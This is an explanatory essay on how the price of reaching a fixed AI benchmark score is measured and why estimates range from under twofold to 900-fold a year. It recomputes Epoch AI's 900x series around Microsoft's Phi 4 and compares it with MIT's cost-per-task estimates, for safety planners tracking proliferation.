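# Pitfalls in measuring the price of a fixed level of AI capability

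## What the price of a capability level is and why safety planners track it

The price of a capability level is the lowest cost, at a given date, of getting an AI model to perform at a stated standard, usually a score on a test. Companies release new models several times a year, and a score that once required the most expensive model soon becomes available from a much cheaper one. Businesses and economists follow this price to judge where AI will be worth using. Safety planners, the people in governments, AI companies and research institutes who prepare for harmful uses of AI, follow it because a capability that only a few organisations can afford today may later become affordable to many. They call this spread proliferation.

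Published estimates of how fast the price falls range from under twofold to 900-fold a year. Choosing a different rate from that range can shift a forecast by years, and the choice depends heavily on what the underlying tests measure.

### Tokens, posted prices and scores

Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in and produce text. They process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, puts an average word at one to two tokens. Sellers run the models on their own or rented computers and charge by the million tokens, often at one rate for input (the text a customer sends) and another for output (the text the model produces). Some models also produce reasoning tokens, which are working notes made before the answer, and the customer pays for those too.

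Input prices in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) range from one cent per million tokens, for small models from the company Liquid, to $150 for OpenAI's o1-pro. Analysts average each model's input and output prices to get a single number. Appenzeller weighted the two equally. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, gave input three times the weight of output in its 2025 analysis, as did Zhu (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence*. These are all list prices. Zhu points out that bulk discounts and private contracts can reduce what customers actually pay, and that the public record does not show by how much.

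Measuring this price also requires a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The literature often uses MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, which consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. A capability level is a score that the analyst holds constant, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond, while tracking how the price of reaching it changes over time.

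Let s be the chosen score and t the date. The price of the level is

P(s, t) = minimum of [price per token × tokens per task], over all models on sale at date t that score at least s.

If a seller charges different rates for input and output tokens, the product becomes a sum of two products, one for each kind. Only models that score at least s count, and a model that scores far above s is treated the same as one that barely reaches it. If no model scores s, the level has no price yet.

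The lowest price for a given capability level usually changes when a new model arrives. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the posted prices of existing models stay roughly constant, while new models offer more capability per dollar. A matched-model index, which follows each product's own price, therefore misses most of the price decline, so some economists prefer a hedonic index, which uses regression to hold quality constant. Most published rates of decline come from the threshold method, which tracks the price of the cheapest model at or above a given capability level.

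Many analysts have dropped the formula's second factor and tracked only price per token. To see what effect this can have, suppose three models are on sale and the threshold is a score of 70%.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.50 | 30,000 | 74% | 1.5 cents |
| B | $3.00 | 2,000 | 71% | 0.6 cents |
| C | $10.00 | 800 | 85% | 0.8 cents |

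Model A is the cheapest per token and the most expensive per question, because it produces so much text. The price of the level is 0.6 cents per question, set by model B. If the analyst raises the required score to 80%, only model C qualifies and the price becomes 0.8 cents. Suppose a year later a new model scores 72% at $1 per million tokens and needs only 600 tokens per question. The price per question drops tenfold, to 0.06 cents. The lowest price per token among qualifying models is still model A's 50 cents per million, so an analyst who tracks only that price would report no change.

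The error can also run the other way. The OECD warned in 2026 that the cost of using AI may rise even as token prices fall, because AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, use far more tokens per task than earlier systems. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by its token prices before estimating any trend.

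Even the full formula counts the cost of every attempt, right or wrong. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the expected cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. A model that costs one cent per attempt and succeeds half the time therefore costs two cents per correct answer. The paper then takes the lowest cost among the available models and a human expert. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini brought the expected cost down to $2.03 a problem. GPT-4o mini has cheaper tokens but brought it down only to $14.67, because the expert had to step in more often. On two-digit addition, by contrast, the reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small Llama-3.1-8B. The cheapest model therefore depends on the task as well as on the score.

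### Converting one rate into another

Analysts express how fast the price falls in several units. The reduction factor F is the price at the start of a year divided by the price at its end, so 10x means a tenth of the price remains. If the price falls by a fraction q each quarter, (1 − q)⁴ of it remains after a year, so F = 1 / (1 − q)⁴. The log rate is the natural logarithm of F.

The main result of Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, is that the price falls 47% a quarter. After four quarters, 0.53⁴, or 0.079, of the price remains. That is about a thirteenth, so the reduction factor is about 13, and its natural logarithm is 2.56. Zhu instead reports a log rate, 0.51. Raising e to that power gives a reduction factor of about 1.7, so the price ends the year at 60% of its starting point, a fall of 40%.

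Yearly percentages are the least helpful of these units when prices fall fast. A tenfold fall is 90% and a 900-fold fall is 99.9%, which look close, but in natural logs they are 2.30 and 6.80. Log rates also add up over time, so waiting times are easy to work out. A price falling 10x a year reaches a hundredth of its present level in two years, while one falling at a log rate of 0.51 a year takes nine.

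### How a capability spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why planners track the price. Dangerous capabilities, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons, probably require high performance, so the developers with the most computing power are likely to encounter them first. Others follow as costs fall. How well society can limit the harm depends on the time in between, when governments and developers can share information, test how dangerous the capability is and use the strongest models for defence, for instance to find and repair software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. A price trend seems to allow planners to estimate this interval in years by dividing the logarithm of the price fall still needed by the log rate.

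The number only makes sense for a particular route, however, and there are three.

The most familiar way to get a capability is to pay for access. The developer keeps the model on computers it controls and sells access to it, so when the price falls, more people can buy access and they can buy more of it. The developer can still monitor customers, refuse requests and close accounts.

A capability can also spread through open-weight models, whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download and run privately on suitable hardware. Pilz and colleagues call the release of weights irreversible, since the developer gives up any control over later use. The user then pays for hardware. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the price of a fixed amount of hardware performance falls by about 30% a year. Smaller models that match the scores of older, larger ones also reduce the amount of hardware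 needed.

Finally, another group can train a new model to the same standard. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell by a factor of nearly 4 a year on average. Better chips and algorithms both contributed.

A trend in posted prices measures the first route, paid access, and gives some information about the second, running downloaded weights. Gundlach and colleagues argue that competition should keep the price of an open-weight model close to the cost of the hardware that runs it, because anyone can host the model. A price trend for open-weight models alone is therefore a reasonable guide to the cost of running downloaded weights, but it doesn't show when weights with a given ability will be released.

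A price trend can be a badly misleading guide to the cost of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that developers can make models cheaper to use by spending more on training. They do this through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and overtraining, in which a small model learns from far more text than would be economical if training were the only expense. An estimate cited in the paper suggests that using ten to a hundred times more computation in training cuts the cost of use roughly tenfold. Prices can therefore fall steeply because a developer spent more on training, without any increase in the number of groups able to train such a model.

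### Where a measured price can go wrong

The formula uses each score without correction, but scores can mislead in four main ways. The first is contamination, which means that a model's training data contains test questions, answers or close copies. A small, cheap model that has memorised answers can reach the line without the ability it represents, so the measured price falls too early. The second is saturation, which means that models score so near the top of a benchmark that it no longer separates them. Models of quite different ability may then pass a line at 95%, and the cheapest of them sets the price.

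Narrow optimisation means training or configuring a system to score well on a test without a matching gain in general ability. Epoch AI observed in 2025 that developers may do this even without leaked questions, by using what they know about a benchmark to guide training, and that this seemed to have become more common since 2024. The last pitfall is a mismatch between what a benchmark measures and what a user or an attacker needs to get done. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group tried six models on tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

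### The tenfold claim of 2024 and later estimates

Later studies often start from a figure that Guido Appenzeller published in November 2024 on the website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Appenzeller used old price pages from the Internet Archive to look for the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, among models from OpenAI and Anthropic and Meta's open-weight Llama models. In November 2021, only OpenAI's GPT-3 reached that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B reached it at $0.06 per million tokens. Appenzeller named this thousandfold fall, equivalent to tenfold a year, "LLMflation".

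A second line, at a score of 83, shows a 62-fold fall in price since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 12-fold a year. The agreement between the two lines somewhat supports the claim, but both use MMLU, and Appenzeller acknowledged that models are easily contaminated with its questions or deliberately trained on them. The figure is also a price per token, so it doesn't account for how many tokens each model needed. It applies only to a fixed level of capability. Appenzeller noted that OpenAI's best model at the time, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch.

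Roodman's 13-fold estimate is close to Appenzeller's. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize that work in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, where they call the quantity the "price of thought" and caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Other estimates are well above or below 13-fold. The table converts them to common units.

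| Source | Published figure | Reduction factor per year | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | 1,000-fold in three years | 10x | 2.30 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold a year, median 50-fold | 9x to 900x | 2.20 to 6.80 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 4.7-fold, 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold a year on three benchmarks | 4.7x to 11.7x | 1.54 to 2.46 |
| OECD | nearly 80% in 27 months | about 2x | about 0.7 |
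| Roodman | 47% a quarter | 13x | 2.56 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 71% a year | 3.4x | 1.24 |
| Zhu | log rate of 0.51 | 1.7x | 0.51 |

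## Epoch AI's 2025 estimate: one small model behind the 900-fold figure

The 900-fold rate at the top of the published range comes from a 2025 Epoch AI analysis by Cottier and colleagues. It is based on four prices spread over seven months. The last price is for Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, and without it the same method gives a rate of roughly 150-fold.

### How the analysis arrives at a rate

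Epoch AI combined its own data with prices and scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. The estimate covered six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, MATH-500 and MATH level 5 (both sets of maths problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), and Chatbot Arena (ratings of chatbots based on people's votes between pairs of answers).

The analysts first set capability thresholds on each benchmark, using the score of every model that beat all earlier ones. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, set a record of 53% on GPQA Diamond in their data, so 53% became the threshold for "GPT-4o's level" on that test.

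They then went through the models in order of release. A model joined the series for a threshold if it met the threshold and cost less per token than every earlier model that had met it. A price cut on an existing model counted as a new entry. The prices in each series can therefore only fall.

Finally, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price over time and converted its slope into a yearly reduction factor. They required at least four prices for each fit. The published table has 21 series, with rates from 9x to 900x a year. Their first example was the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, which fell 40x a year. That threshold involves some guesswork, because they had no GPQA result for the original GPT-4 and assumed it scored the same as a version released three months later.

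Because these are prices per token, the analysts left out reasoning models. They found that the cost of running whole tests fell at broadly similar rates (the largest gap was 200x against 400x).

### Recomputing the 53% series

The published table lists every price used in each fit, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The fit for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond uses four prices.

| Model | Release date | Days since start (t) | Price per million tokens | Natural log of price (y) | Score |
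|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 0 | $7.50 | 2.015 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 38 | $6.00 | 1.792 | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 September 2024 | 134 | $2.19 | 0.784 | 61% |
| Phi 4 | 13 December 2024 | 214 | $0.12 | −2.120 | 53% |

A least-squares fit picks the line that makes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Writing t̄ and ȳ for the averages of the two columns, its slope is

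b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)².

t̄ is 96.5 days and ȳ is 0.618. The numerator is −519.0 and the denominator is 27,947, so b is −0.01857 per day. Multiplying by 365 gives a log rate of decline of 6.78 a year, and e^6.78 is about 880. This series is the fastest in the table and the source of the rounded 900x figure.

Without Phi 4, two other models that score above 53% become price records, since they had been excluded only because Phi 4 was cheaper. They are DeepSeek-V3, at $0.48 on 26 December 2024 (day 227), and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.18 on 5 February 2025 (day 268). With five points, t̄ is 133.4 and ȳ is 0.428. The numerator is −738.8 and the denominator is 53,775, so b is −0.01374 per day. The log rate is 5.01 a year, and the reduction factor is about 150x.

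The two versions end at similar prices. In February 2025 the cheapest qualifying model cost 12 cents with Phi 4 included and 18 cents without it. The rates differ sixfold mainly because of timing. Phi 4 cut the record price by a factor of 18 in under three months, and the series ends there because nothing cheaper followed. The fit uses only record prices, so the flat weeks afterwards don't affect it. In a crude calculation from first price to last, the fall from $7.50 to $0.12 works out at about 1,160x a year if the period ends in December and about 280x if it includes the flat weeks to 5 February.

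Four points are also too few to estimate the error well. A standard 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from a slight yearly rise in price to a yearly fall of more than a millionfold. With the five prices that remain without Phi 4, the interval runs from about 31x to 730x. Both intervals are only a rough guide, because they assume independent errors and a list of falling records does not have them. Still, they show that the data are also consistent with rates many times lower than 900x. Gundlach and colleagues found far lower rates, which they attribute partly to having almost ten times as many models per benchmark in their fits.

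### Phi 4 in the other series

Phi 4 is the last and cheapest model in nine of the 21 series. These nine are among the 12 series from GPQA Diamond, the two maths benchmarks and HumanEval. Refitting six of them with and without Phi 4 gives the following rates.

| Threshold and the model that set it | Rate with Phi 4 | Rate without Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 33% (GPT-4) | 42x (6 prices) | 75x (5 prices) |
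| GPQA Diamond, 50% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 47x (6 prices) | 34x (7 prices) |
| GPQA Diamond, 53% (GPT-4o) | 880x (4 prices) | 150x (5 prices) |
| MATH-500, 79% (GPT-4o) | 710x (4 prices) | no fit (3 prices) |
| MATH level 5, 48% (GPT-4o) | 710x (4 prices) | no fit (3 prices) |
| HumanEval, 71% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 9x (6 prices) | 13x (5 prices) |

Phi 4 can also make the fall look slower. At GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, it arrived seven months after Gemini 1.5 Flash and cost only one cent less, which flattened the fitted line. Removing it raises the 40x example to about 75x. On the two maths series at GPT-4o's level, Phi 4 was again only a cent cheaper than the previous record, but it supplied the fourth price that each series needed for a fit.

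The three fastest rates in the table all depend on Phi 4. Among the 19 series that would still have enough prices without it, rates range from about 9x to about 285x, the fastest being for GPT-4 Turbo's level on MATH-500. That range is still very wide, and many fast declines don't depend on Phi 4.

Phi 4 sets no price record on MMLU or Chatbot Arena at GPT-4's level or above, so these two benchmarks provide a comparison. On MMLU, it scores below both thresholds in that range, 86% and 87%. On Chatbot Arena, it passes GPT-4's rating of 1186, but Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B had already done so at $0.07, and Phi 4 falls short of the next threshold, 1256. The fitted price declines for these levels are about 16x and 35x on MMLU and about 75x, 250x and 170x on Chatbot Arena.

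The last of those, 170x, is for GPT-4o's level, so its series begins with the same model on the same day as the 880x series. It is close to the 150x that GPQA Diamond gives without Phi 4. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because four of the five prices are the same in both series and Chatbot Arena is also a flawed measure of ability. Still, Phi 4 would not have qualified for a buyer who wanted a model that matched GPT-4o in both science questions and people's votes. For that buyer, the price would have fallen at a rate of about 150x to 170x a year over those nine months.

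### What Phi 4 could and could not do

Microsoft's Phi 4 is small for a model with its scores. It has 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40% of the training tokens were synthetic, meaning that other language models had written them, mostly as exercises and worked reasoning. The model went through this material almost 14 times. Another 15% was web pages that models had rewritten, 20% was computer code and 10% came from sources such as academic papers and books. Ordinary web text made up only 15%.

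The later stages of training had a similar emphasis. In preference tuning, a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt. In the first of two rounds, 53% of the pairs came from multiple-choice questions, the format of GPQA Diamond, and 31% from maths. Microsoft measured Phi 4 at 47.3% on GPQA Diamond before preference tuning and 56.1% afterwards, so this stage lifted the model above the 53% threshold. Over the same two rounds, its scores fell from 82.8 to 75.5 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, and from 66.2 to 63.0 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Its scores rose on other tests, including Microsoft's internal benchmark, so the tuning was not aimed at GPQA alone.

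The finished model's results are uneven when set beside those of GPT-4o, the model whose level it is supposed to have reached.

| Test | What it covers | Phi 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science, multiple choice | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | competition maths | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | general knowledge, multiple choice | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval | short programming tasks | 82.6 | 90.6 |
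| DROP | reading comprehension | 75.5 | 80.9 |
| PhiBench | Microsoft's internal mix of tasks | 56.2 | 72.4 |
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA | short questions about obscure facts | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Some of these gaps need careful interpretation. Abdin and colleagues object to the SimpleQA figure because they trained the model to decline questions it could not answer, which the scoring formula penalises. They also think the DROP score understates the model's ability. But they accept that IFEval shows a real weakness, and attribute it to synthetic data that focused on questions and reasoning. The PhiBench result is perhaps the most informative, because Microsoft's team wrote its questions to cover a broad range of skills and used the results to guide Phi 4's training, yet the model still finished 16 points behind GPT-4o.

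Microsoft took several precautions to keep test questions out of Phi 4's training data. It searched the data for word sequences that matched the benchmarks, including GPQA, and removed the matches, but it acknowledges in its report that such filters miss rephrased questions.

The AMC 10 and AMC 12 provided a better check because their questions were new. American high-school students sat these multiple-choice contests, which lead towards the Mathematical Olympiad, in November 2024, after Phi 4's training data were complete. Microsoft ran Phi 4 on the 78 distinct questions after it had chosen the training settings. Phi 4 outscored much larger models but not the reasoning model QwQ, which Microsoft put in a different class because it costs about ten times as much to run. Microsoft disclosed that it had seen the contest scores of two other candidate versions before making its final choice. All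 three versions averaged above 89 points out of 150, so that choice cannot explain much of the result.

The AMC result is good evidence that Phi 4's skill in competition maths is real. It is weaker evidence about GPQA Diamond, because nobody ran an equivalent test on fresh science questions. It also doesn't show whether the model's skills are narrow, since an AMC paper is another set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, close to what the model had practised.

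Whether $0.12 is the right price depends on the use. For someone who needs answers to self-contained science and maths questions, Phi 4 may well have provided GPT-4o's level at that price. But matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond does not mean matching it on everything it can do. A safety planner who assumed it did would have concluded in December 2024 that a broad set of abilities had become about 60 times cheaper in seven months, when only some of them had.

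### Why the threshold method favours lucky scores

Phi 4's score in Epoch AI's table is 53%, exactly the threshold. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so one percentage point is about two questions. If Phi 4 had got two more wrong, it would have dropped out of the series and the rate would have been 150x instead of 900x.

Repeated tests of the same model routinely differ by more than that. On the 33 GPQA Diamond evaluations that Epoch AI could compare, its scores differed from those of Artificial Analysis by 2.9 points on average. Microsoft's score for Phi 4 is about three points above the one in the table. The thresholds at 50%, 53% and 56% are only three points apart, yet their fits give 47x, 880x and about 240x.

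Statisticians treat the questions on a test as a sample from a larger pool of questions that could have been asked. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out, is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n).

With s at 0.53 and n at 198, the standard error is 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. Suppose a cheap model's true ability is 51%, two points below the threshold. It passes if luck adds at least two points, which is a little over half a standard error. Under a normal distribution, the chance of that is about 29%.

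The analyst will usually get the price right if only one such model is on the market. But if there are ten and their errors are independent, at least one will pass about 97% of the time (1 − 0.71^10), and one pass is enough to set the price.

This is selection error, and it does not cancel out. Cheap models tend to be weaker, so a model that undercuts everything else above the threshold is more likely than the others to have passed by luck. A lucky pass stays in the series permanently, while a good model that narrowly fails through bad luck can raise the measured price only until another cheap model passes. The error also tends to grow, because later dates have more cheap models near any given threshold. It therefore lowers later prices more than early ones and makes the fall look too steep.

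The thresholds in the 2025 analysis are themselves record scores, which are more likely than other scores to include some luck. If GPT-4o's 53% overstated its ability, later models had to clear a threshold somewhat higher than GPT-4o's true ability warranted, which would delay the measured fall in price and offset some of the upward bias in the rate. Nobody has worked out the net effect for these series. The upward bias probably grows as more models compete, whereas any error in the threshold stays the same because the threshold is set only once.

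The figure of 97% is too high for real tests because it treats the models' errors as independent, when all ten models answer the same 198 questions. If those questions happen to be slightly easier or harder than the larger pool, every model's score rises or falls together. Miller expects scores on individual questions to be positively correlated even between unrelated models, and uses a correlation of 0.5 in a worked example. With that value for every pair, the chance that at least one of the ten models passes drops from 97% to about 74%. It would fall to 29%, the chance for a single model, only if the errors were perfectly correlated.

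Testing two models on the same questions also makes it easier to tell which is better. But the analyst has to compare the answers question by question and account for the number of comparisons, and a price series built from published averages does neither. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six open models on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that claims about which of two models ranked higher held up only when the analysis did both.

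In practice, the size of the error is clearer for leaderboards than for prices. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined the top models on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the tasks, re-ranked the models on each, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full test. They then scaled that excess to the full number of tasks. Because each draw used the same tasks for every model, the method allows for correlated errors. The estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven of the benchmarks.

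Those estimates are for the highest score on a leaderboard, so they don't apply directly to the threshold method, which selects the cheapest model scoring above a line. But they suggest that an error of a point or more is common even after allowing for shared questions, and one point was enough to decide whether Phi 4 counted. The problem is worst where many models have similar ability. Keeping the questions secret does not remove it, because it comes from the limited number of questions. Halving the error takes about four times as many questions.

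Xu and colleagues also tested their correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring the winners on the other half. Averaged across benchmarks, the top score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. A price analyst could similarly choose the cheapest qualifying model on one set of questions and confirm that it qualifies on another before using its price. GPQA Diamond is rather small for this, since each half would have 99 questions and a standard error of about five points, so a second benchmark of the same skill would work better.

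### How far the fastest rates can be projected

The fastest trends all begin after January 2024. When Epoch AI excluded earlier prices from every series, the median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year, which it took as a sign that prices in general had begun to fall faster. A shorter series gives a less reliable slope, but the errors should raise some rates and lower others, so the fourfold rise in the median is better evidence of a real acceleration than the 900x figure. However, the later data cover little more than a year, and a handful of models, several of them from Google, set most of the record low prices in that period.

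Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, published that December, described the finding more cautiously, as a more than tenfold drop in price per token at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025. It added that any existing capability would soon be very cheap "if these trends hold up". In the opening paragraph of the original analysis, Epoch AI had also said it was less clear that the fastest price drops would persist, because they had occurred within the previous year.

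## The MIT estimate: price per token against price per task

Epoch AI's 2025 rates are for prices per token and exclude reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT included reasoning models and measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. In their study, first published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, they found that the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5x to 10x a year, compared with Epoch AI's median of 50x.

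### Cheap tokens and expensive answers

A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared the actual costs with the list prices. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but running all the tasks cost $643 with Gemini and $527 with GPT-5.2. The model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of 252 comparisons, each between two models on one set of tasks. In a revised version of the paper, with 12 sets of tasks, the share was 32%.

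Reasoning tokens cause most of these reversals. On one competition problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 wrote fewer than 600 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash more than 11,000, which made Gemini's answer 2.5 times as expensive. When Chen and colleagues set the cost of reasoning tokens to zero, the number of reversals fell by 70%. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning tokens account for a median of 94.7% of the cost of a reasoning model's run.

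Tokens are also an inconsistent unit because developers split text into them differently. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that the small model Qwen-3.5-9B turned the same prompts into about twice as many tokens as OpenAI's GPT models did.

The reversals compare total bills, including the cost of wrong answers, so they don't give the price of a fixed level of ability. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, measured cost and accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American maths contest. A correct answer cost 2.5 cents with GPT-5.6 Terra, which solved 28 problems, and 21.6 cents with Claude Fable 5, which solved all 30. Moon also ran Claude Sonnet 5 once with reasoning effort explicitly set to high and once with the setting left blank, which also means high effort according to the developer's documentation. The explicit setting cost about 15% more per call, with no detectable difference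 in accuracy. Small details of a test can therefore change the measured price even when the model, problems and token prices stay the same.

### Pricing a whole benchmark run

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model through a benchmark once by multiplying its token prices at the time by the number of tokens it used. They took the prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's pages from April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest seller of each model. The token counts, which include reasoning tokens, came from Epoch AI's records of its own benchmark runs.

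The study covers three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models. OTIS Mock AIME consists of practice papers for the AIME contest. SWE-bench Verified, a flawed set of software-repair tasks, has only 21 prices for 19 models.

For each benchmark they fitted the equation

ln(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + ε,

where t is time in years and ε is the part of the cost that the equation leaves unexplained. The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near the top, so going from 85% to 95% counts as about three times as much progress as going from 50% to 60%. They chose it because earlier research suggests that scores follow this kind of S-shaped curve as computation increases. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at an unchanged score, so the reduction factor is e^(−β₂). For GPQA Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67, and e^1.67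 is 5.3.

Like a hedonic index, the method has no cut-off score, so a model that gains or loses one point by luck, as Phi 4 might have, barely changes the result.

The main estimates use only models on the cost frontier. They exclude a model if an earlier one had a higher score and a lower cost, since a buyer who cared about cost would have no reason to choose it. The table gives reduction factors per year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

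| Benchmark | Cost frontier | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8x (2.1 to 6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7x (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0x (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x (0.7 to 32) | 1.6x (0.4 to 6.9) |

A factor below 1 means that the price rose, so the SWE-bench Verified data are consistent with no fall in price. The AIME rate is close to the 13-fold yearly fall that Epoch AI (2026) reported in September. Even the GPQA Diamond interval is wide enough to matter for planning, because a hundredfold fall in price would take about two years at its upper end and about five at its lower end. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the regression assumes independent errors but some models appear several times at different prices.

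Gundlach and colleagues think that the rates for all models are lower because many developers care about things other than cost on these tests, such as speed. Restricting the sample to the cost frontier may also exaggerate the fall. Early models had few rivals to beat, while later ones had to improve on dozens, so the later part of the sample contains only unusually good or lucky models.

The rate of decline also differs widely between score levels, which the averages don't show. When the MIT group sorted models by GPQA Diamond score and followed the cheapest in each band, the price fell 31x a year in the highest band and 1.7x in the lowest. They suggest that developers of stronger models may have made more use of distillation, or of designs that run only part of the model for each token. The faster rate is more worrying for safety planners because dangerous capabilities probably require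 a high-scoring model. It is also less certain, because models with such scores were on sale for only part of the period.

### Why the rate is lower than Epoch AI's

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding a slower fall in prices than Epoch AI did in 2025. They counted the tokens each model used, and newer models use more. Their data begin in April 2024, so they miss the first year or so of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had far more models per benchmark than Epoch AI did.

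Dates are the weakest explanation, because Epoch AI's rates rose when it excluded prices from before 2024. The number of models probably matters more, because a single small model substantially changed several of Epoch AI's series.

Counting tokens should matter most for reasoning models, but it does not always make the fall in price look slower. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about 5x a year, even though the price per token more than tripled.

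According to the same article, the 2025 analysis is not ideal evidence. Epoch AI now considers it probably "unusually vulnerable" to contamination and to developers tuning their models for benchmarks. The article's own rough estimate is 5x to 10x a year, in line with the MIT result. However, counting tokens corrects only the cost side of the calculation. If a cheap model's score overstates its ability, the MIT regression has the same error as an estimate based on price per token.

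### Cost per correct answer

The cost-of-pass measure, which divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success, also gives moderate rates for one of its two main maths tests. Erol and colleagues followed the lowest cost per correct answer from May 2024 to February 2025 and fitted the curve

cost = a · e^(−bt) + c,

with t in months. The first term halves every ln(2)/b months, which came to 2.6 months for MATH-500 and 7.1 months for AIME 2024. Over a year, those halving times give reduction factors of 2^(12/2.6), or 24.5x, and 2^(12/7.1), or 3.2x. Both apply only to the part of the cost above the floor c, so the total falls more slowly.

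The two rates differ almost eightfold, although both tests cover competition maths and the models and months are the same. Part of the difference may come from the human expert, whose fee sets the starting price. When a new model solves a problem that previously needed the expert, the average cost drops even if the problems that models could already solve cost as much as before. The cost for AIME 2024 was 81% lower than it would have been without reasoning models, despite their higher token prices.

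Dividing by the success rate also assumes that the user can try again and recognise a correct answer. This is reasonable for an attacker testing whether a piece of code breaks into a computer, but less so for someone asking a science question without knowing the answer. For that person, cost-of-pass overstates the value of a cheap model that is often wrong. Taking the most common answer from three or four attempts, a standard way to make a model more reliable, saved no money on any of the six tests Erol and colleagues used.

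### Whether companies are selling at a loss

AI companies may sell below cost to win customers, which would make falling prices a poor measure of technical progress. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked at open-weight models, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of hardware. The firms that host these models also have less reason than a model's developer to charge much less than the hardware costs.

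The price of open-weight models on the cost frontier fell 4.6x a year on GPQA Diamond (2.2 to 9.6) and 4.7x a year on AIME (1.9 to 11.3). Better chips account for part of this, since hardware prices falling 30% a year contribute a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Dividing by that factor leaves 3.2x and 3.3x, which the group rounds to 3x a year for technical progress in models and software. The group attributes the rest of the overall fall to competition, so the factors in each column multiply to the total.

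| Part of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better models and software | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Remainder (competition, margins or losses) | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Total | 5.3x | 11.7x |

On GPQA Diamond the remainder is small, so losses at the large AI companies can explain little of the trend. On AIME they might explain more, but the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap so much that the difference could be chance. The same comparison isn't possible on SWE-bench Verified, because Epoch AI had run almost no open-weight models on it.

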